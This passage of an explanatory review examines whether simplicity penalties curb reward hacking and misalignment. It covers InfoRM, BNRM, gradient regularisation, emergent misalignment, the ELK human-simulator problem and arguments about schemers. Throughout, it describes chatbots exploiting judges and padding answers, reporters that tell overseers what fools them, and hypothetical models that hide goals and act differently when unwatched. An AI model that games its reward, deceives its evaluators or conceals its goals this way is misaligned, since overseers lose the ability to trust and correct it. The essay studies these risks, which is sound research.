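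They trained four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that tested helpfulness and prompts that tested whether the model avoided harm. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, and the rest were ties:

| Language model | InfoRM, helpful prompts | InfoRM, harmless prompts | InfoRM with outlier penalty, harmless prompts |
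|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 to 9.9 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 to 9.1 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 to 14.7 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 to 12.1 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

The bottleneck alone did well on helpful prompts, but on harmless prompts it lost more often than it won with two of the four models. Adding the outlier penalty reversed both results.

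These comparisons change both the reward model and the penalty on the chatbot. To isolate the effect of the reward model, we can compare how the standard model and InfoRM, each with a KL penalty, did against InfoRM with the outlier penalty. On helpful prompts with Llama3, the standard model won 6.9% of comparisons and lost 71.2%, while InfoRM with a KL penalty won 16.8% and lost 62.4%. InfoRM did better on both kinds of prompt with all four language models, though only slightly on harmless prompts with Qwen2.5. This suggests that the reward model itself had improved.

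InfoRM's accuracy also rose on comparisons from other sources. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2 and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5. On held-out comparisons from the training source, accuracy hardly changed with most models. The experiments had no gold score, so the evidence that reward hacking fell comes from GPT-4's judgements and distances in InfoRM's own latent space.

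Chatbots trained with InfoRM gave shorter answers, which Miao and colleagues take as evidence that the bottleneck removes information irrelevant to people's preferences. But the bottleneck favors features that predict people's choices well for the amount of information they use, whether or not those features are relevant to what people want.

Suppose that when two answers are both correct, annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time and the clearer one 60% of the time. Recording either feature takes 1 bit, but length saves 0.119 bits in predicting the choice and clarity saves only 0.029. With β at 0.08, a feature that takes 1 bit must save more than 0.08 bits to be kept, so the bottleneck keeps length and drops clarity. A β high enough to remove length would also remove clarity. The shorter answers in the experiment may mean that the standard reward model had relied on length more than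 the comparisons justified, which a bottleneck can correct.

### Building the score from a few factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict how the reward model calculates its score. Their model, BNRM, uses

r = Σ θ_k Φ_k

where θ_k is how strongly an answer activates factor k, and Φ_k is the weight of that factor for all answers. There are 1,024 factors, and neither θ nor Φ can be negative, so no factor can lower a score. Both are random variables. Training minimises

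ln(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) + η [ KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ)) ]

where q is the learned distribution and p is a fixed prior.

Suppose three factors stand for accuracy, length and politeness. A short, correct answer activates them by 2, 0.5 and 1, and a long, wrong one by 1, 3 and 1. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores 2.7 and the correct one 2.45. If the weight on length falls to zero, the wrong answer scores 1.2 and the correct one 2.2. Duan and colleagues report that the weights Φ corrected a misleading pattern in θ in this way in 25.5% of test cases.

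A sparsity penalty alone does not target length, though. A reward model needs only one non-zero weight to reward length, whereas judging quality may take dozens of factors. If annotators often chose longer answers, a penalty on the number of factors used could favour keeping length and dropping several of the others.

The main test of length bias used the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for BNRM, but accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. Random scores would have a correlation near zero and an accuracy of about 50%, so a low correlation doesn't show that a reward model has learned to recognise quality. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.4%, and about two thirds of that gain came from the Easy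 pairs.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. On RewardBench, the standard model scored 64.5% and BNRM 72.5%. With a penalty ten times weaker than the recommended one, BNRM scored 72.7%, although its average over four test sets was lower. The KL term is lowest when a factor exactly follows the prior, which in the published algorithm is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the term doesn't favour switching a factor off completely. Some of the sparsity comes from the ReLU units that set the scale of each factor. Comparing the same architecture with and without the KL term would separate the penalty's effect from the architecture's.

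Duan and colleagues also trained two chatbots with BNRM and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They report that the average score rose by 12.15 points for one chatbot and 6.57 for the other. However, the averages they give for the original chatbots don't match the individual scores, and recalculating them gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. More than half of the first chatbot's total gain came from one trivia benchmark, and four of the five other methods did better than BNRM on the second chatbot.

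Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first chatbot, each with one answer from before this training and one from after. On average, they preferred the new answer in 51% of cases and the old one in 31%. This suggests that the training helped, but it doesn't show that BNRM did better than a standard reward model would have.

Inspecting the factors could still help find unwanted rules. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe the most important factors and sorted the descriptions into seven groups, such as refusing unsafe requests and giving shallow answers. When they repeated this with other random seeds, another language model and another dataset, four of the seven groups appeared every time. With the other language model, one factor appeared in three groups, so a factor doesn't always stand for a single reason.

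### Staying where the score changes slowly

Researchers had already used gradient regularisation to find flat minima in supervised learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the training of chatbots. They leave the reward model unchanged and maximise

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the chatbot's average score from the reward model, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the chatbot's weights. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the score. To estimate its effect, one takes a small step along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and compares the two.

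The theory assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar answers. If the reward model gives two similar answers very different scores, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers never differ by more than 0.1, but 10% of the pairs the chatbot produces are similar answers whose reward model scores differ by more than 2. A theorem in the paper then implies that the reward model's average Bradley–Terry loss over all the chatbot's pairs is at least 0.025 higher than the true reward's. Under further assumptions, a chatbot in a flatter region is less likely to produce similar answers with such different scores.

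Whether the assumption holds depends on how similarity is measured. Changing one digit can make a correct mathematics answer wrong, so answers with similar wording can deserve very different scores. Ackermann and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead, for example by using a language model's internal activations. Their proof is for continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but chatbots produce discrete words.

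In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, using another language model as the judge. Although the judge had access to the correct answers, the trained model learned to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed as the gradient norm rose. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. They also report that the method did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, including some with learned reward models.

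The method targets errors that make the score change sharply. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown whether the method keeps the chatbot out of regions where the score is wrong but changes little. For example, a reward model might give a slightly higher score for each extra sentence. The gradient would be small, so the penalty would do little to stop the chatbot from padding its answers.

### Rewards written as a list of principles

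Another approach states the reward in ordinary language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. Methods from 2025 and 2026 extract rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge can apply to an answer. In this approach, a simple reward is one stated in few sentences, and anyone can read it.

Such a list of principles works like a two-part code, in which the principles are the model and the choices they fail to predict are the errors. "Prefer the longer answer" would score very well by this standard if annotators often chose longer answers. But a person can see this principle and delete it, which is an advantage over a penalty on weights.

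But the list is only part of the reward. At about 10 bits per word, a list of 100 words takes about 1,000 bits. The judge that Ackermann and colleagues used has 1.5 billion parameters, which take 24 billion bits at 16 bits each. These bits can be left out when comparing two lists for the same judge, because they add equally to both, but they should be counted when asking how easy the reward is to exploit, because the chatbot is optimising against how the judge applies the list, including the judge's mistakes. In the mathematics experiment, the intended criterion was simply whether an answer matched the correct one, and the chatbot still found answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

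Removing the judge doesn't solve the problem either. A common rule-based reward for mathematics adds one score for a correct final answer and another for putting it in the required format. A short program can compute both, and it has no memorised patterns to exploit. But Ackermann and colleagues found that chatbots trained on such a reward could focus too much on the format, even though its purpose was to make answers easier to check.

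### Is lower complexity the cause?

InfoRM's outlier penalty may work for a reason other than simplicity. Miao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which lowers an answer's score when the reward model has little evidence about that answer. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the compared answers resemble the original chatbot's. On this account, the penalty works by keeping the chatbot near familiar answers, whether or not the reward function is simple.

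The bottleneck may still help the outlier penalty indirectly. Outliers in InfoRM's latent space reliably corresponded to reward hacking, while those in a standard reward model's did not. Compression might therefore make unfamiliar answers easier to detect, even if it leaves some misleading features in the score.

Ensembles also suggest that simplicity isn't necessary for reducing reward hacking. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and some versions lower the score when the models disagree. An ensemble takes more bits to describe than a single model, yet Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ensembles reduced reward hacking. In their own tests on Llama3's helpful prompts, InfoRM beat one such ensemble in 36.1% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, a much smaller margin than against the standard model with a KL penalty. But in tests by Duan and colleagues, an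 ensemble scored 65.2% on RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for InfoRM and 72.5% for BNRM, so combining several models doesn't explain all of the gains in accuracy.

If penalties work by preventing memorisation, they should help most when data are scarce or labels are wrong. BNRM's lead over the standard model on RewardBench did shrink from 8.0 to 5.0 points when training comparisons rose from 40,000 to 400,000. The evidence on wrong labels is mixed. When Duan and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the labels in the smaller dataset, BNRM's lead fell from 8.0 to 6.5 points with one language model but rose from 4.0 to 13.1 with another.

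A direct test would keep the architecture, data and KL penalty fixed, vary only the strength of the simplicity penalty, and score the results with a gold model. It should be run on two kinds of misleading data, one with random label errors that give the reward model accidental patterns to memorise, and one with labels that consistently favour longer answers. If lower complexity protects against exploitation by preventing memorisation, a stronger penalty should raise the peak gold score in the first case, at least until it starts to remove useful features. It should help much less in the second case, and could do harm by removing more complicated signs of quality before it removes length.

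## When is the simplest solution not the intended one?

A simplicity penalty ranks rules only by their length and how well they fit the data. It selects the intended rule if every shorter rule fits noticeably worse and every rule that fits better is noticeably longer. Whether these conditions hold depends on the amount of data.

### A window of dataset sizes

With more than about 490 comparisons, the correctness rule has a shorter total description than the length rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Tom Marty and colleagues add a third kind of rule, which can replace the intended one with still more data. They assume the data come from several environments, such as groups of annotators with different habits, and compare three predictors. A robust predictor uses only features that have the same link to the label in every environment. A spurious predictor uses a simple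 feature whose link to the label varies, and does well only because one environment is more common than the others. A Bayes-optimal predictor infers each input's environment and uses everything that predicts the label there.

Suppose two firms supplied the comparisons, and the wording of a question reveals which firm handled it. A rule that recognises the firm and predicts its annotators' mistakes might take 2,000 bits to state and err on only 0.5% of comparisons. The total description lengths, in bits, are:

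| Comparisons | Length rule | Correctness rule | Firm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 208 | 2,005 |
| 1,000 | 479 | 281 | 2,045 |
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 1,008 | 2,454 |
| 100,000 | 46,910 | 8,279 | 6,541 |

The correctness rule has the shortest total between about 490 and 51,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, a preference for simplicity does harm because it selects the length rule. With more, the preference no longer rules out the firm rule, which saves more than its extra length. That rule will fail on a chatbot's users, because their questions come from neither firm.

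The weight λ on a simplicity penalty moves the window, because multiplying the length of the rule by λ has the same effect on the choice as dividing the number of comparisons by λ. With λ at 10, the window runs from about 4,900 to 510,000 comparisons. A designer with 100,000 comparisons would then get the correctness rule instead of the firm rule, but a designer with 1,000 would get the length rule instead of the correctness rule.

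There may also be no dataset size or λ that selects the correctness rule. If the firm rule took only 210 bits, for example, the shortest description would switch directly from the length rule to the firm rule at about 470 comparisons.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch where the code lengths predict. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. Each digit was red or green, and the link between colour and label was reversed between the two environments. In some experiments, the last column of pixels also contained a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment had its own set of patterns, so a network that memorised them all could identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour.

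One experiment tested the lower end of the window, using images without watermarks. 75% of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape always predicted the label but was harder to learn. Another experiment tested the upper end. The two environments were equally common, so colour was useless without the watermark. Because the labels contained random errors, shape predicted them only 85% of the time. Colour and watermark together always predicted the label, but using them required memorising 100 patterns.

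To predict the switches, they trained networks on copies of the data in which they had shuffled every feature except one. The regret of the prequential code gave the description length of a predictor that uses only that feature. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. The feature whose shuffling reduced accuracy most was the one the network relied on most.

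The predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped using colour earlier when it predicted the label less reliably. They relied on the digit's shape for longer when there were more watermark patterns to memorise. In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell.

The code lengths come from networks of the same kind as those in the test. The experiment therefore shows that how fast networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they choose when several are available. It does not show that they choose the shortest program. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and shifted from one feature to another gradually rather than all at once. Separate experiments tested the two ends of the window, so no single dataset showed both shifts.

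Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can act as a regulariser, by making complicated but unreliable features not worth their added complexity. A designer would need to know how much data the model can see before it learns those features, and finding out takes test data from an environment that the training set leaves out. With such data, the designer could often remove the unreliable feature directly. Adding more varied environments is safer, since it makes the spurious feature less predictive, so the model needs less data to stop using it.

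### Broad and narrow misalignment

When two rules fit the training data equally well, adding more data of the same kind doesn't determine which one a model learns. This problem arises in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the original finding was published had not expected it.

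A preference for short descriptions is one possible explanation for why training on harmful medical advice can lead a model to give harmful advice on other topics. Two rules fit the training data: "give harmful advice", and "give harmful advice on medical questions and good advice on everything else". If the narrow rule's extra condition takes 20 bits to state, a simplicity prior makes the broad rule about a million times as probable. More medical examples won't change that, but examples of good advice on other topics would. If the broad rule gives each good answer a probability of 1% and the narrow rule gives it 99%, each example favours the narrow rule by 6.6 bits, so four examples would make the narrow rule more probable.

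Real models are not ideal compressors, so the explanation needs evidence about how simple each solution is for a network. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters by adding rank-one matrices in only nine layers. A change of very low rank is therefore enough to cause broad misalignment, but this doesn't show that misalignment confined to one task would need a more complex one. Soligo and colleagues compared the two in a 2026 paper and, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce. "Easier" could mean that it takes a smaller change in the weights, needs fewer training examples or better survives disturbance, and these measures can rank two solutions differently.

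Li and colleagues dispute how broad the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 combinations of model and dataset, and scored the answers to 822 prompts for "evilness". Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average activations of the training prompts. The evilness of the fine-tuned models' answers fell as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such relation. On this evidence, models don't learn "give harmful advice" as a rule for every topic.

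The correlation probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because it uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the layer with the strongest relation. For three of the four datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it wasn't strongly related to distance.

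Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had earlier claimed that models misaligned by different datasets converge on similar directions in activation space. Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its answers worse.

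These findings are compatible with a preference for simplicity if simplicity is measured relative to the model's existing representations. A rule such as "be harmful on inputs like these" may take few bits to specify if the model already represents similar inputs close together. Its scope would then depend on which inputs the original model treats as similar, so a designer couldn't predict it from the rule's wording.

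### A translator and a simulator

Sometimes nobody can supply the examples that would distinguish two rules. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would look fine, even though the predictor must have represented the trick to forecast the video correctly.

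Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an additional network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can label only the cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter can answer all of those correctly. A direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when the designer needs the answer.

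If people mislabel some cases, the simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, so that both reporters have the same training loss and only the regulariser determines which one training favours. They look for counterexamples, meaning any consistent situation in which a proposed regulariser would favour the simulator. A counterexample doesn't have to be likely, because they want a method that works in the worst case.

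They make both reporters concrete by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. One of the person's variables might be whether the diamond is in the vault, while the predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. The translator needs a formula for each human variable in terms of the predictor's variables. The simulator needs the whole human network and a method of inference.

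#### Penalising complexity

Suppose the human network takes 10 million bits to describe and has 5,000 variables that each take 1,000 bits to translate. The translator then takes 5 million bits, so it is simpler than the simulator, which takes 10 million. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, each variable might take 10,000 bits to translate, and the translator would take 50 million. The simulator would still take 10 million, because it uses only the video and the human network.

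Using a separate reporter for each question helps at first, because translating "diamond" alone would take 10,000 bits, while a simulator would still need most of the human network. But Christiano and colleagues see no upper limit on how complex even one translation could become. They concede that their example with layers of physics is unrealistic, but think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks. They apply this concern to almost every complexity penalty, including weight decay and early stopping.

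#### Penalising computation time

A limit on computation might favour the translator because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to infer everything from the video. A larger predictor can again reverse the order. If it has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean combining a huge number of them, while simulating a person takes the same amount of computation as before.

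This counterexample is weaker than the one for complexity. People can't do perfect inference about the world, so a simulator can always use more time to get closer to the best human answer. A translator can reuse much of the inference the predictor has already done, and its advantage may grow with the predictor. The regulariser could then work if the training questions were hard enough. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach than about their earlier ideas and can't rule out a dataset that makes it succeed. But the translator would have to be a better use of extra computation than every other improvement to the simulator, and questions too hard for both reporters wouldn't help.

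One can also penalise the computation needed to produce whichever activations the reporter reads. The predictor represents the diamond before it forecasts the video, so the translator could stop reading earlier. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor doesn't yet represent whether the diamond will be gone, but people's belief that it is safe can already be inferred from its activations. A reporter that answers as soon as either the diamond's fate or people's belief is settled would save computation, but its answer would be wrong if he then steals the diamond.

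#### Penalising inconsistency

Two robberies could be almost identical except that one leaves a visible tear in the fake picture. A simulator would report a theft only in that case, and someone comparing the two answers might notice the inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest checking that answers are consistent across many inputs. A simulator would have to keep its false answers consistent across all of them, which could take more computation than answering honestly.

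A dishonest reporter could still learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. Consistency isn't enough to establish the truth, since people sometimes need simplicity to choose between consistent theories. The effort of passing the checks may also depend mainly on the human network, in which case cheating would take less effort than translating once the predictor is large enough. But Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and think that consistency checks make penalties on computation more plausible.

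### What the prize competition added

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then invited proposals from the public. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published by then, but it didn't have to solve the problem. The organisers describe a new counterexample to each main family of proposals.

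Several proposals were in effect parsimony objectives. One would compress the predictor's activations until they could still be used to answer a set of questions but no longer revealed what the video shows, much like an information bottleneck. The organisers' counterexample is a compressor that computes what a person would believe about those questions and stores only that. This would compress better than honest translation because it discards everything that has no meaning for a person. It is unclear whether a network could compute this, and the Alignment Research Center agrees that compression makes a dishonest reporter's task harder.

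Another proposal would require answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief puts up the false picture faster and faster, until it happens between two camera frames. The simulator's answer flips suddenly at that point, while the translator's stays the same. Penalising the flip requires a measure of how close two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's activations. But a predictor might store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the activations but reverses the answer. A smoothness penalty would then penalise the translator.

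A third family would train reporters for a series of increasingly capable predictors and penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. An honest reporter might then incur the smallest penalty, since the early translator is simple and each update to it is small. This fails if a predictor gradually introduces a new way of representing the world. The translator would need a new part all at once, and adding a simulator for that part might incur a smaller penalty.

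The counterexamples rule out guarantees, but they don't show how often training would produce a simulator. Measuring that would take experiments with networks whose internal knowledge researchers can check.

### Naming the evaluator's weaknesses

A more optimistic view is that pretrained models will correct people's errors, because the intended behaviour is the simplest one that nearly fits the feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than those labels. Training the strong model on related text first improved the results, as expected if this makes the right concept easier to pick out. But the strong models still copied some errors. Harris and colleagues think that systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with the user, will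 persist because a short rule explains a large share of the feedback.

One proposal is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then ask the trained model to answer as if for a better evaluator. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility as stated in the prompt. During training, s was between 0.5 and 1.5. After training, the prompts described an evaluator with s = 0.

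| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Of the nine runs in the average, six learned to respond to the description and three stayed as agreeable as before. In another experiment, on political questions, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% the model scored before any training on the biased articles.

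The method puts the evaluator's bias into the input, so a rule for honest answers no longer has to compete with it on description length. The arithmetic experiment is a mild test of this idea, because honesty already earned more than agreement whenever s was below 1. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, not discover what a more knowledgeable evaluator would accept. In discussing similar proposals, the Alignment Research Center had raised the harder case in which every training label comes from some fallible evaluator. The simplest rule that fits may then be a model of how those labels arise, and it need not give the truth when asked about an evaluator better than any in the data.

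### Does simplicity favour hidden goals?

The human simulator behaves well in training because the training data don't reveal its flaw. A schemer is a model with goals of its own that deliberately behaves well in training to gain power later. Some researchers fear that training favours schemers because many different goals would motivate this behaviour, so a simple one is more likely to be among them.

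In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines this argument and first separates several meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program that results from writing the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this measure because training has a limited number of parameters available, and using fewer for one purpose frees others to improve performance. He sets aside "trivial simplicity", in which a hypothesis counts as simple just because it has a high prior probability. If most high-scoring models were schemers, "training selects a schemer" would be simple in this sense, even if no individual schemer were simpler than an honest model.

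Carlsmith estimates that a goal such as honesty takes at most about a million parameters to represent in a model with a trillion, if 1% of the model's parameters store at least 10,000 concepts of that kind. A schemer can't save even these million parameters, because it has to understand what its trainers want in order to cooperate with them.

The argument that simplicity favors schemers is stronger if it concerns the complexity added by turning an existing concept into a goal. An honest model has to pursue the goal its designers specified, while a schemer could pursue whichever suitable concept the network can most simply connect to its decisions. So even if every model needs the same concepts, there are more goals that would produce a schemer.

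Carlsmith thinks a schemer would save very few parameters by having a simpler goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, specifying an average one takes no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer would save at most 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters. The schemer might also need extra parameters to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop.

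Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If it favours simpler functions because they free up parameters, the 50 bits should be compared with the model's total capacity, and the saving is negligible. If training instead selects each function with a probability near 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, a saving of 50 bits makes a schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely as an otherwise identical honest model. But a schemer also has to plan when to cooperate, and if that takes more than 50 bits, the honest model becomes more likely. Measuring complexity in a different description language could also reverse a gap of this size.

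### Counting solutions

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against the related claim that training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than honest models earn a high reward. They point out that the same reasoning implies that networks always overfit. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and almost every function that gives the right sum for 992 of them fails on the rest, yet a network trained on 992 pairs generalised. Networks generalise even though they can also represent functions that don't. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and these were often close to the network that ordinary training finds.

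Counting relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided, so counting goals gives a different answer from counting behaviours. Belrose and Pope also deny that a trained network is likely to have a separate slot for a goal, where training could insert a simpler goal without changing the rest of the network. They see a goal as a summary of how a system behaves, so they recommend predicting behaviour from the training data without assuming hidden goals.

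They object to the version of the argument based on simplicity under two meanings of "simple". If "simple" means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, calling schemers simple only repeats that they are likely, a trivial sense that Carlsmith also rejects. If it refers to the biases that networks have, the evidence seems to count against schemers. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

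The overfitting example is a strong objection to bare counting but a weaker one to the simplicity argument, because a bias towards simple functions is a leading explanation of why networks don't overfit. Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. It causes errors on new examples from the same source, and engineers have had decades to choose architectures and training methods that avoid it. A schemer would do well on those examples because, like the human simulator, it differs from the intended model only where the designer has no reliable labels. Success on ordinary test data is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't a schemer.

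The bias towards gradual functions also depends on how one measures a change in the input. A cue that nobody is watching may change only a few words of the text. But if the model has a feature that tracks whether it is being tested, those words could change its activations a lot, and behaviour that changes sharply with the text would then change gradually with that feature. Researchers could check whether a given model has such a feature and how strongly its behaviour depends on it.

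The theory that training picks the simplest possible goal makes another testable prediction. Carlsmith notes that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. He doubts this would happen and expects learned goals to stay closer to what was prominent in training. Li and colleagues' results partly support his doubt, since the harmful behaviour their models learned was strongest on prompts close to the training data. But those models misbehaved openly, and a model that hides its goals might follow a different pattern.
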